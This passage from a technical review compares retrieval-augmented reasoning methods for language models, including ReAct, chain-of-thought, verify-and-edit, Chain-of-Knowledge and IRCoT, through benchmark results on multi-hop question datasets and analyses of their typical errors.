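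On FEVER, ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points. A true claim and a false one may differ in a single detail, and in the examples Yao and colleagues print, the claim usually names the page to check. One claim is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Chain-of-thought labelled this true, while ReAct opened the film's page and found the year 2007. A simple search tool is enough for a task like this because it needs one accurate fact and hardly any planning.

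The two-point gap between ReAct and chain-of-thought on HotpotQA deserves some caution. In an appendix, Yao and colleagues compare PaLM with GPT-3 on 500 of the questions, using ReAct for both. PaLM scores 29.4%, the same as chain-of-thought in the main comparison, and GPT-3 scores 30.8%. With 500 questions the standard error is about 2.0 points, so the choice of questions could easily explain why PaLM's ReAct score was 27.4% in the main comparison. The main comparison must have used a different set, because every score on 500 questions would be a multiple of 0.2, and one of the main scores is 28.7%. If that set was the full validation set of 7,405 questions, the standard error was only about half a point and the gap is probably real for this model and prompt, but a test on a few hundred questions could easily have shown a tie.

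### What went wrong in the failed runs

To find out why the scores differed, Yao and colleagues read about 100 solutions from ReAct and about 100 from chain-of-thought. About half of each set had reached the right answer.

| | ReAct (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers** | | |
| Sound facts and reasoning | 94 | 86 |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 6 | 14 |
| **Wrong answers** | | |
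| Reasoning error, including loops | 47 | 16 |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23 | – |
| Invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 56 |
| Right answer, but not in the label's words | 29 | 28 |

Searching changed the kinds of mistakes far more than their number. Invented facts went from causing over half of the failures to causing none, while the share caused by reasoning errors nearly tripled and useless searches accounted for another 23%. The difference among correct answers is much weaker evidence, since 6% and 14% of 50 are three and seven runs.

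Exact match counts a correct answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In one example, the question was whether Vanderbilt or Emory University was founded first. The chain of thought dated Vanderbilt to 1873 and Emory to 1836, concluded that Vanderbilt came first, and then answered Emory, which is correct.

Combining these percentages with the scores makes the gap look even smaller. Correct answers with sound reasoning come to 0.94 × 27.4 = 25.8% of all questions for ReAct and 0.86 × 29.4 = 25.3% for chain-of-thought. If answers that exact match rejected only for their wording are added to the original scores, the totals are about 48% for ReAct and 49% for chain-of-thought. With samples this small, neither method is clearly ahead on either measure. The labels can also be out of date, which particularly disadvantages a method that reads the current Wikipedia. When a question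 asked about the size of a hotel that had since grown, ReAct found the new figure, which did not match the label.

The reported rate of zero hallucinations among ReAct's failures may be slightly too low. One question asks for the nationality of the man who developed the dictator game, an experiment in economics. ReAct answered "Israeli" where the label has "Israel-American", and Yao and colleagues class this as a mismatch in wording. But ReAct reached its answer through the wrong bridge entity, Amos Tversky, when the game goes back to his close collaborator Daniel Kahneman. The answer came close only because both men were Israeli. The printed run omits a step, so Tversky's name could have come from a retrieved page or from the model's memory.

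The largest category, reasoning errors, includes poor plans as well as loops. One question lists nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. ReAct's first thought was to search for all nine, and it began with Harvey Fierstein and Linda Hart. Nine searches would exceed the seven-step limit, and the page about the musical would have been a better place to start.

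### How an empty search derails the next thought

In another run, the question was which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. The search for San Marco returned a page about a district of Venice, and in its next thought the model accepted this page and moved on to the other game. The search for About Time found no page and no similar titles. The model then stated that *About Time* is a 2013 film and concluded that San Marco came out first. The answer was right, but the model had found neither game and had recalled the film from memory.

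ReAct's format explains much of this. The model has to write a thought after every observation, and that thought normally builds on what the search returned. When the search returns nothing, the model has only the question, the earlier steps and its memory to work from. It can rely on memory, as it did here, and then ReAct has the same weakness as chain-of-thought. Or it can write nearly the same thought as before, which leads to a similar search and another empty result. Yao and colleagues describe the repetition of earlier thoughts and actions as a frequent error specific to ReAct.

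In *FireAct*, Chen, Shu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of empty search results. They gave GPT-3.5 a Google search tool, then gave each search a 50% chance of returning only the word "None". ReAct's score on 500 HotpotQA questions fell from 31.4% to 20.8%. It fell about as far, to 22.6%, when the faulty searches returned an unrelated result instead.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally*, a 2026 paper on agents that investigate using software tools, reports that ReAct agents still repeat the same calls.

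 The great majority of the repeats in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* were failed calls that the agent ran again without correcting them.

### Switching between the two methods

Chain-of-thought and ReAct fail in different ways, so Yao and colleagues tried using each as a fallback for the other. One rule starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if ReAct has not finished within seven steps. The other starts with self-consistency over n chains and switches to ReAct if even the most common answer has too few votes:

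largest votes(a) < n ÷ 2

In the invented example of 21 chains about Lost Gravity, "Germany" won with nine votes. That is fewer than half, so under this rule the question would go to ReAct, which could answer it with two searches.

Starting with ReAct gave the best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, and starting with self-consistency gave 34.2%. Both rules work because they use signs of failure that can be detected without knowing the right answer. A run that never finishes has failed, and a split vote suggests that the model's memory is unreliable on that question.

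The first rule also gives an idea of how often ReAct got stuck. It changes nothing about the runs that finish, so the whole gain of 7.7 points must come from questions on which ReAct gave no answer. If u is the share of such questions and p is the share of them that the vote gets right, then

u × p = 0.351 − 0.274 = 0.077

If the vote did as well on these questions as on the rest (p = 0.334), u would be about 0.23. Questions that ReAct fails to finish are probably harder than average, which would make p lower and u higher. So ReAct seems to have run out of steps on roughly a quarter of the questions, or more.

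The second rule raised self-consistency's score by only 0.8 points on HotpotQA but by 4.2 on FEVER, where ReAct was the better fallback. The combinations also matched the score of a 21-chain vote with only three to five chains.

Neither rule can catch a confident mistake, such as a wrong answer that most chains share or a ReAct run that finishes with the wrong entity. Chen and colleagues estimated that picking the best of three methods for each question would score 52.0%, compared with 32.4% for picking at random. The 52.0% is a ceiling because it requires hindsight that no real system has.

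### Training on ReAct examples

On two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four methods with prompting alone but the best after fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 ReAct runs that had reached correct answers and trained both models to reproduce them. They did the same for the other three methods, direct answering, chain-of-thought and Act. After ReAct fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

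Yao and colleagues' explanation for this is that training on direct answers or chains of thought mostly teaches the model particular facts, which are of little use for new questions, whereas training on ReAct or Act runs teaches it how to find facts. The models also learned the style of HotpotQA's answers, which raises exact-match scores, but that would have helped all four methods.

Chen and colleagues found a similar gain with newer models. After training on 500 successful runs by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4% to 39.2%, and Llama 2 7B from 14.8% to 26.2%. Training also made GPT-3.5 more robust to failed searches. When half of the searches returned "None", the trained model still scored 33.6%, more than the untrained model scored with a working search tool. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's runs included some bad search results and showed how to recover from them. On Bamboogle, a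 separate set of 125 two-hop questions, training on HotpotQA raised the score only from 40.8% to 44.0%, a difference of four questions.

### Tool, format or decoding?

The weak search tool clearly lowered ReAct's score. Searches that returned nothing useful accounted for 23% of its failures, or about 17% of all questions, though a better search tool would not have fixed all of them. But the tool can't be the main reason ReAct didn't beat chain-of-thought, because fine-tuned ReAct models did beat it using the same tool.

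A better search tool does not make ReAct consistently beat chain-of-thought either. Using Google search, Chen and colleagues found that ReAct scored higher than chain-of-thought with GPT-3.5 (31.4% against 28.0%) but lower with GPT-4 (42.0% against 45.0%). On 500 questions, neither difference is much larger than chance would produce. The reversal still makes sense, since a model that has stored more facts has less to gain from searching for them.

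The fixed alternation of thought, action and observation seems to be a bigger problem. Yao and colleagues argue that it gives the model less freedom in how it reasons, and reasoning errors were twice as common as searches that returned nothing useful. Fine-tuning removed the disadvantage without changing the format, which suggests that the format is hard to learn from six examples rather than harmful in itself.

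A third possible cause of ReAct's loops is greedy decoding, which makes another repeat likely once the context is full of repeated steps. Yao and colleagues suspected this but did not test it. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) offers indirect support from models that attempted competition mathematics without a search tool. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 83% of failed chains contained a loop under greedy decoding and 48% under random sampling. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 52% and 38%. Many loops remained under sampling, so a different decoding method would probably have reduced ReAct's loops without eliminating them.

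### How much depends on the examples in the prompt

If the format is hard to learn from a few examples, the choice of examples should matter. The most detailed test comes from Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which the player does household tasks such as putting a clean knife on a counter. The standard ReAct prompt for this game contains two solved examples of the same kind of task as the new one. When both examples came from a different kind of task, success collapsed for all four models:

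| Model | Same kind of task (%) | Different kind of task (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 6.6 |

The tasks share most of their actions, so a model that had learned a general method from the examples should have performed better. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate examples that resemble the task they are given.

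They also questioned whether the thoughts need to alternate with the actions. Moving all the thoughts to the start of each example raised the three GPT models' scores by 17 to 20 points and lowered Claude 3 Opus's by about 7. Replacing the thoughts with text that contained no information about the task made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models' scores and seemed to help GPT-4. But Claude 3 Opus's score fell from 56.6% to 30%, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters.

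These results only partly apply to HotpotQA. On a bridge question, the model can write a plan before its first search, but it can write a thought that names the bridge entity only after searching. The finding about similar examples is more worrying because the HotpotQA prompt has only one example with a bridge entity to find, and bridge questions make up much of the dataset.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Zaharia and Potts, 2024) compared hand-written reasoning with automatically selected examples on HotpotQA. With GPT-3.5, ReAct scored 33.0% using the hand-written reasoning and 31.0% using the automatically selected examples. With Llama 2 13B, the scores were 28.3% and 24.7%. Writing the reasoning by hand therefore helped a little at most.

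Having suitable examples at all can matter much more. *ClusterFewshot* (Bar Haim, Katz and Wolf, 2026) ran ReAct on 1,500 HotpotQA questions with a modern retriever and up to 20 steps. With the basic prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 24.5%. Three automatic methods of improving the prompt, each using at most four solved examples, raised this to between 44.8% and 45.9%. The 14-billion-parameter version started at 47.8% and reached between 52.2% and 54.7%. Some of the gain may come simply from more runs submitting an answer, since those that never did counted as wrong. Even so, changing the prompt raised the smaller model's score by about ten times the gap between ReAct and chain-of-thought in the original experiment.

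## How does verify-and-edit work, and which errors can it correct?

In verify-and-edit, the model first reasons from memory in ordinary sentences, and searches only afterwards, to repair chains that it seems unsure of. ReAct, by contrast, mixes searching with reasoning from the first step, and the model has to pick up an unfamiliar format from a few examples. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that faulty chains often combined wrong facts with sound logic, so they designed verify-and-edit to replace the facts and keep the logic. It raised accuracy on both multi-hop datasets they tried. But it doesn't correct mistakes the model is confident about, and a correction to the first hop may never reach the second.

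### The procedure

The model starts by sampling five chains of thought at a temperature of 0.7. Each answer gets a score, which adds up the weights of the chains that end in it:

score(a) = sum of pᵢ over every chain i whose answer is a

The weight pᵢ depends on the probability the model gave the chain, and the score can range from 0 to 5. If the best answer scores 3 or more, the model keeps it without searching. Zhao and colleagues chose 3 to imitate a majority of five. The rule is probably a little stricter than a majority, because three chains that each count for slightly less than one vote add up to less than 3.

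If no answer reaches 3, the model takes the chain behind the best-scoring answer and edits it sentence by sentence. With q as the original question and oᵢ as the sentence, each edit goes as follows:

u = a checking question, which the model writes from q and oᵢ

v = the text that a search with u returns

w = a one-sentence answer to u, which the model writes after reading v

oᵢ ← w

After the last sentence, the model reads q and the edited chain and writes a new final answer.

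Zhao and colleagues tried three search systems: Wikipedia's own search, Google, and the retrieval part of DrQA, a 2017 question-answering system. With Wikipedia and DrQA, a small language model then picked the three sentences most similar to the checking question, so the main model processed little text for each edit.

In the main example in the Verify-and-Edit paper, a chain contains the claim that John Nyskohus played for the Norwegian football team "Odd Greenland". The claim sounds plausible, and nothing marks it as a guess. The checking question is "What team did John Nyskohus play for?", and the search returns a passage that names Adelaide City, an Australian club. The model puts Adelaide City into the chain and answers the original question again.

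Nyskohus also played for another Australian club, USC Lion, so the checking question has more than one true answer. A passage about USC Lion could have led to an edit that was true but didn't help answer the original question. Any checking question can lose clues that the original question contained. This happens in one of the worked examples in the prompt, where the original question asks which British-Irish girl group based in London filled two positions in *The Voice of Ireland*, a television singing contest. The checking question is "What girl group is based in London, England?", which fits many groups besides Little Mix.

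### Why the checking question starts from the original question

Verify-and-edit avoids searching for the doubtful sentence itself. Zhao and colleagues explain why with a question about the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961. If the chain wrongly states that this president is John Kennedy, a search for that sentence would tend to return pages about Kennedy, because his name is in it.

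A checking question can go wrong in the same way if the model writes it from the sentence alone. Suppose the user asks about the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the model's sentence names John Kennedy. "When is John Kennedy's birthday?" would expose the mistake, since Kennedy was born in 1917, but the answer wouldn't identify the right president. "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?" leads to Barack Obama. The useful question keeps the detail the user gave (the date) and asks for the one the model supplied (the name). The model needs both the original question and the sentence to write it, so the prompt contains both.

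### What the edits achieved

Zhao and colleagues measured every version against self-consistency with the same model, text-davinci-003. The scores are exact match.

| Text used for the edits | Adversarial HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (self-consistency only) | 31.2 | 27.7 |
| Wikipedia search | 35.7 | 33.1 |
| DrQA | 36.0 | 31.1 |
| Google | 37.7 | 33.6 |
| The dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8 | 37.2 |

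On FEVER, where most claims need only one fact, accuracy rose from 52.0% to between 53.3% and 53.9%.

All three search systems improved results on both multi-hop datasets, and this consistency is stronger evidence than any single gain. On HotpotQA, the gains were 14, 15 and 20 questions. The paper describes a HotpotQA test set of 250 questions, but its scores fit one of 308. On the 1,000 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, the gains ranged from 34 to 59 questions.

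Zhao and colleagues also asked two doctoral students to judge which chains were more factually consistent. For each of 50 HotpotQA questions, the students compared one chain from self-consistency with one from verify-and-edit with Google, shown in random order. They preferred the edited chain 53% of the time and the original 17%, and called the rest ties. The students often disagreed about individual chains. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

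The method edited only about 40% of questions, so both chains should have been nearly the same on the other 60%. Only 30% of the comparisons were ties, so the 50 questions probably came mostly from the edited ones. If so, the preference applies to edited chains rather than to the method's output as a whole.

### What better paragraphs changed

The model scored 19.1 points higher on HotpotQA when it searched only the four trimmed paragraphs that Ye and Durrett had prepared for each question than when it used Google. The model, the questions and the editing steps were the same, so the text that the searches returned was the method's main limitation on HotpotQA. Zhao and colleagues treat this version as an upper bound for a method with a good retriever, but the bound is generous because no real search would return so little text with so much of it relevant.

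The edits seem to have worked well when the evidence was good. If the model edited 40% of the HotpotQA questions, it could have scored at most 71.2% (31.2 + 40), and it gained 25.6 of those 40 points. The rule that decides when to edit sets this limit. When Ye and Durrett put the same kind of paragraphs directly in the prompt, the slightly older text-davinci-002 scored 82.4% with chain-of-thought.

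On 2WikiMultiHopQA, switching from Google to the dataset's own paragraphs added just 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their set-up suggests several causes. They do not describe trimming the 2WikiMultiHopQA paragraphs, so the three sentences the model read had to come from more text. The prompts for writing edits also differ. In the HotpotQA prompt, the worked examples answer whole multi-hop questions from a mixture of true paragraphs and altered copies, almost exactly like the dataset's own paragraphs. A single edit could therefore bring in the facts for both hops. In the 2WikiMultiHopQA prompt, each worked example answers a question about a single fact.

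The rule for choosing which chains to edit may also have worked badly on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Zhao and colleagues report an AUC, which measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, of 35.0 for self-consistency on HotpotQA and 17.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Uninformative scores would give 50 under the most common definition of AUC, and about 28 (the accuracy itself) under another used for such tests. The 2WikiMultiHopQA figure is below both, so the answers on which the chains agreed may have been wrong more often than the rest. In that case, the method would have made many of its edits on the wrong questions, and better paragraphs could not have changed that.

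None of these explanations has been tested directly. The unusually clean HotpotQA paragraphs are probably the largest factor. If so, the 9.5-point total gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA is the better guide to what a good retriever could add.

### Disagreement as a signal to search

Zhao and colleagues also varied the threshold on HotpotQA. As they raised it from 0, the method edited more chains and accuracy improved, peaking near 3. Beyond that, accuracy fell because most of the additional chains were already correct and the retrieved text introduced mistakes. The method therefore needs a reasonably good signal of when to leave a chain alone.

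Disagreement among the chains is a useful signal but misses a great many errors. The clearest figures come from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Knowledge*, a follow-up by largely the same group that used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and a similar rule. Of 308 HotpotQA questions, 86 had too little agreement and went on to the editing stage. Self-consistency had answered 103 of the 308 correctly. Even if every one of those correct answers was among the 222 that the method left alone,

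222 − 103 = 119

wrong answers were also among them. That is at least 58% of all the wrong answers, and the method never ran a search for any of them. Some will have been wrong only in their wording, since exact match is strict, but wording is unlikely to account for most of them.

Zhao and colleagues report figures of 40% edited and 31.2% correct. If 60% of questions were left unedited because their answers had high agreement, and only 31.2% of all answers were correct, then at least 29% of questions had wrong answers with high agreement. Yet they state that very few wrong answers had high agreement. That statement and the 31.2% accuracy can both be true only if the model edited much more than 40% of the HotpotQA questions.

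#### Mistakes that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined these shared mistakes in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked nine models of different sizes single-fact questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and SciQ, a science dataset. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A greater share of a larger model's errors therefore can't be detected by a vote.

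One detector they tested measures how much the samples differ in meaning. It was good at separating right answers from errors that varied across samples, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, where 0.5 is chance. For self-consistent errors, the AUC was between 0.36 and 0.54. This is partly true by definition, since they selected errors on which the samples agreed, but it also shows that the size of the vote doesn't further help distinguish these errors from right answers.

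A second model may help, because different models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the internal representations of the model that gave the answer, then added a second classifier that used another model's representations of the same answer. This improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. Verify-and-edit samples all five of its chains from one model, so it can't benefit from the differences between models.

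Outdated facts produce the same kind of confident error. In *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could take account of changed facts. They used a version of MQuAKE in which every question depends on at least one changed fact, so an ideal rule would trigger an edit every time. They argue that disagreement among samples works less well here because the model is highly confident in its outdated facts. Their method first retrieves text for each step, then asks the model whether the text contradicts the step. This requires a search for every step, including those that were right.

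#### Does the signal save any searches?

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to search, using Llama 3.1 8B and 500 questions from each of six datasets. One method measures how similar the model's sampled answers are to one another. Each score below is the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer.

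| Dataset | Never search (%) | Always search (%) | Search when samples differ (%) | Searches per question under that rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.6 | 61.0 | 64.6 | 0.22 |
| HotpotQA | 28.6 | 41.0 | 41.0 | 0.95 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 31.8 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 0.97 |
| MuSiQue | 10.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.00 |

On TriviaQA, the rule skipped nearly four in five searches and gave slightly better answers than always searching or never searching. On the multi-hop datasets, it called for a search almost every time. A classifier had learned the cut-off from training questions, and searching nearly every time is sensible for a model that can answer fewer than a third of multi-hop questions from memory. Similarity among samples was also a weaker guide to what the model knew on the multi-hop questions, with an AUC of 0.69 on HotpotQA, 0.63 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 0.59 on MuSiQue, compared with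 0.74 on TriviaQA.

These results don't contradict the finding that editing confident answers does harm, because Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave the model the retrieved text along with the question, before it had written a correct chain that the text could spoil. The results suggest that the signal saves little when the model knows few of the answers.

### Which mistakes an edit can repair

Once a chain reaches the editing stage, the outcome depends on where the mistake is. The easiest case is a correct bridge entity followed by a wrong fact. One question in Zhao and colleagues' examples asks how many children's books the writer of the sitcom *Maid Marian and Her Merry Men* has written. The chain correctly names Tony Robinson but states that he has written seven. The second checking question is about Robinson's children's books, the search returns 16, and the new answer is correct.

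Answering again can also correct a reasoning error if the chain contains the necessary fact. Another question asks which brand's comic character inspired a song on the 1977 album by the band Suicide. The original chain contains the phrase "the Marvel Comics character Spider-Man" and gives the answer as Spider-Man, which is the wrong character and not a brand. The edit replaces Spider-Man with Ghost Rider. The model then answers "Marvel Comics", which was already in the original chain.

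A chain with a bad plan is harder to correct because the algorithm replaces sentences one for one and never adds, removes or reorders steps. If the model compares the release dates of two films when the question is about their directors' ages, the edits can correct the dates and still leave the question unanswered. The prompts make missing steps more likely, since every example chain for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA has exactly two sentences. Some 2WikiMultiHopQA questions need four facts, such as the directors of two films and both directors' birth dates. A model that follows the examples has to fit these into two sentences or leave some out.

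#### When the second sentence is about the wrong entity

A wrong bridge entity is the most serious case for multi-hop questions, because the mistake carries over into the next sentence. Suppose the chain for the question about the president's spouse is wrong in its first step:

o₁ = the president born on 4 August 1961 is John Kennedy

o₂ = John Kennedy's spouse was Jacqueline Kennedy

The first edit replaces Kennedy with Obama. For the second edit, the model receives the original question and o₂, but not the edited o₁. The natural checking question is who John Kennedy's spouse was, and any good search will confirm that she was Jacqueline Kennedy. The edited chain then contains two true sentences about two different presidents. To answer correctly, the model has to ignore the second sentence and recall that Obama's spouse is Michelle Obama. It can probably do this for a famous couple, but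 not for the spouse of an obscure film director, which is the kind of fact that made a search necessary.

The original question is in the prompt, so the model could avoid this error by writing a checking question that describes the president instead of naming him. But neither worked example for 2WikiMultiHopQA shows this, because both check the first sentence of a chain. The prompt for writing the edit does not help either, because it contains only the retrieved text and the checking question.

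One of Zhao and colleagues' printed examples shows this problem. The question was which show, other than *Hello Ross*, the comedian Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016. The chain's first sentence wrongly names *The Tonight Show Starring Jimmy Fallon*, and the second adds that Fallon hosts it. The first edit changes the show to *Chelsea Does*. But the second checking question is "What talk show is hosted by Jimmy Fallon?", so the second sentence stays true but irrelevant. The final answer is still correct because the first sentence already contains it. Zhao and colleagues present this as a success for the step in which the model answers again, and note that errors often carry over from the first sentence to the second in this dataset. If the question had been about a detail of the show, such as when it was first released, no sentence in the edited chain would have contained the answer.

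### Correcting the steps in order

Li and colleagues identified this weakness in verify-and-edit and changed the order of work in *Chain-of-Knowledge*. Their method corrects the first sentence, discards the rest of the chain, and has the model write a new second sentence that follows from the corrected first one. It then checks the second sentence in the same way. In symbols, with o′ for a corrected sentence:

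verify-and-edit: o₂ → o₂′, using q and o₂

Chain-of-Knowledge: (q, o₁′) → new o₂ → o₂′

An example question in *Chain-of-Knowledge* asks for the birth year of the Argentine actor who directed *El Tío Disparate*. The first draft names the wrong director, Fernando Birri. Verify-and-edit would then check Birri's birth year. Chain-of-Knowledge replaces Birri with Palito Ortega before the model writes its next sentence, so that sentence is about Ortega.

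The method also searches more kinds of source than verify-and-edit, using Wikidata and tables as well as Wikipedia for factual questions. A better score could therefore come from the sources rather than the order of the edits. To separate the two, Li and colleagues ran a version that uses the same sources but edits each sentence independently. All scores below are exact match on the 308 HotpotQA questions, with ChatGPT.

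| Method | Three examples in the prompt (%) | Six examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 29.9 | 34.4 |
| Self-consistency | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| Verify-and-edit | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| Chain-of-Knowledge, sentences edited independently | 31.2 | – |
| Chain-of-Knowledge, sentences edited in order | 34.1 | 35.4 |

With three examples, editing sentences in order scored 2.9 points higher than editing them independently, a difference of nine questions out of 308. The extra sources seem to have contributed nothing here, since the independent version scored slightly below verify-and-edit. This fits the argument about the second sentence, but a difference this small is weak evidence. With six examples, Chain-of-Knowledge answered only three more questions correctly than verify-and-edit, and Li and colleagues did not run the independent version.

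Verify-and-edit also did poorly in the six-example results. It beat self-consistency by one point and only matched a single chain of thought without search. The smaller gain may be partly because the method was rarely triggered, since ChatGPT's chains disagreed on only 28% of the questions.

The facts in the chains improved much more than the answers. Li and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker to compare sentences with Wikipedia. It rated 54.3% of first sentences and 52.1% of second sentences as accurate in self-consistency's chains, compared with 66.3% and 69.5% in Chain-of-Knowledge's. The larger improvement in the second sentence is consistent with the idea that a corrected first hop helps the next one. But without the same measurement for independent editing, we can't tell how much of it came from correcting the sentences in order.

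Getting the facts right did not always produce the right answer. In a further comparison with self-consistency on HotpotQA and FEVER, two volunteers judged 50 Chain-of-Knowledge chains that had ended in a wrong answer. They found the facts better than in the original chain in 44% of cases, and in 73% of those they thought the improved chain should have led to a better answer. So in roughly a third of the failures, the model had better facts but did not use them properly. For instance, ChatGPT labelled the claim that Anne Sullivan, Helen Keller's teacher, was born in June 1866 as supported, even though both sentences of the corrected chain gave her date of birth as 14 April 1866.

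## Does better searching change the result?

ReAct's weak search tool only partly explains its low HotpotQA score. When later experiments used a proper retriever with ReAct and similar methods, alternating reasoning with searches usually beat both chain-of-thought and a single search. But the benefit depends on the model and often levels off or reverses after a handful of searches.

### Using each sentence as the next query

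The clearest early test is IRCoT, short for interleaved retrieval guided by chain-of-thought. Trivedi and colleagues, who also created MuSiQue, introduced it in the 2022 paper that the Lost Gravity example comes from. The model never has to compose a query, because each sentence of its reasoning serves as one. With q as the question, P as the paragraphs collected so far and s as a sentence:

P₀ = the paragraphs that a search with q returns

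sᵢ = the next sentence, which the model writes from q, Pᵢ₋₁ and its earlier sentences

Pᵢ = Pᵢ₋₁ plus the paragraphs that a search with sᵢ returns

The first search finds the page about the ride Lost Gravity, and the model writes that Mack Rides manufactured it. A search with that sentence can then find the page about Mack Rides, because the sentence contains the company's name. If the model writes several sentences at once, the program keeps only the first, so the model can't answer the second hop from memory before searching for it. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is" or after eight steps.

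The program then passes the collected paragraphs, at most 15, to a reader, which is the same model with a fresh prompt. The reader answers the question from scratch. When Trivedi and colleagues instead took the answer from the chain that guided the searches, GPT-3's F1 on MuSiQue fell from 36.5 to 31.5. The reader probably does better because it sees all the evidence at once, whereas the model wrote the chain's first sentences before the program had retrieved the later paragraphs.

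The retriever was BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the words it shares with the query. Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single BM25 search that could also return up to 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT's reader had no larger allowance of text. They tested 500 questions per dataset, using GPT-3 and several sizes of Flan-T5, a family of smaller models from Google. These are the results for GPT-3:

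| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | IIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer F1, no search | 47.5 | 41.2 | 25.2 | 52.1 |
| Answer F1, single search | 53.6 | 54.8 | 29.4 | 49.8 |
| Answer F1, IRCoT | 60.7 | 68.0 | 36.5 | 49.9 |
| Rise in gold-passage recall, IRCoT over single search (points) | 11.3 | 22.6 | 12.5 | 21.2 |

On the three standard datasets, IRCoT found more of the gold passages than a single search did, and F1 rose by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1 points, or about 0.6 points for each point of recall gained on each dataset. The largest Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, gained 9.4, 15.3 and 5.0 points. A 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with IRCoT beat GPT-3 with a single search, though GPT-3 is 58 times larger. Only the smallest Flan-T5, with 0.2 billion parameters, found more gold passages without giving better answers.

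The reasoning also became more accurate. Trivedi and colleagues checked GPT-3's chains for 40 questions per dataset and counted the chains with at least one false fact. IRCoT reduced that number by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultiHopQA compared with a single search. One MuSiQue question asks when the governorship ended in the city where the pope who wrote the letter *Sacerdotii Nostri Primordia* died. From memory, GPT-3 named the wrong pope. A single search corrected only the fact closest to the question's wording, so GPT-3 named John XXIII but placed his death in Rome and answered 1870. With IRCoT, it found that he died in Vatican City and correctly answered 1952.

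#### Why better recall did not help on IIRC

Each question in the IIRC dataset comes with a passage that contains only part of the information needed to answer it. The rest is on other Wikipedia pages. IRCoT found far more of the missing evidence than a single search did, but GPT-3's F1 barely changed and was slightly higher with no search. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 already knew many of the missing facts.

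Their other results support this. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which presumably knew less, gained 2.5 points from IRCoT over a single search. When GPT-3 had to answer directly, without writing a chain, its F1 was 40.9 with no search, 40.1 with a single search and 47.9 with IRCoT. The extra passages evidently helped GPT-3 only when it could not write out what it remembered.

### ReAct with the same retriever

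Trivedi and colleagues also compare IRCoT's exact-match score on HotpotQA, 49.3%, with the 35.1% scored by the best ReAct combination. They warn that the comparison is not direct, because the two experiments used different models, document collections and question samples.

In *PAR2-RAG*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both methods with the same retriever, which gathers a large set of candidate passages and then uses a second model to pick the best five. They tested 500 questions per dataset, and an LLM graded the answers. In one setting, GPT-4.1 guided the searches and wrote the answers. In the other, GPT-4.1 still guided the searches, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote the answers.

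| Method | MuSiQue, GPT-4.1 (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-4.1 (%) | MuSiQue, o3 (%) | 2WikiMultiHopQA, o3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 20.4 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 79.4 |
| Chain-of-thought | 33.8 | 72.4 | 44.0 | 80.4 |
| ReAct | 43.2 | 72.4 | 57.5 | 86.4 |
| IRCoT | 49.8 | 82.0 | 59.0 | 83.0 |
| PAR2-RAG, first stage only | 53.9 | 83.5 | 62.7 | 91.2 |
| PAR2-RAG | 61.5 | 89.6 | 63.9 | 90.4 |

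ReAct beat chain-of-thought in three of the four columns and tied in the fourth, which is better than it did on HotpotQA in 2022. The better retriever is probably one reason, but the models, datasets and scoring also changed.

Even with a better retriever, ReAct often missed documents it needed. On MuSiQue, it retrieved every necessary document for only 24.0% of questions, compared with 42.0% for IRCoT. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the figures were 38.6% and 62.2%. The two methods shared a retriever, so the difference must come from their queries or from how long they kept searching. One possible reason is that IRCoT searches after every sentence of reasoning, whether or not the model needs more evidence, while ReAct lets the model stop searching and answer at any step.

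#### Repeated searching does not suit every model

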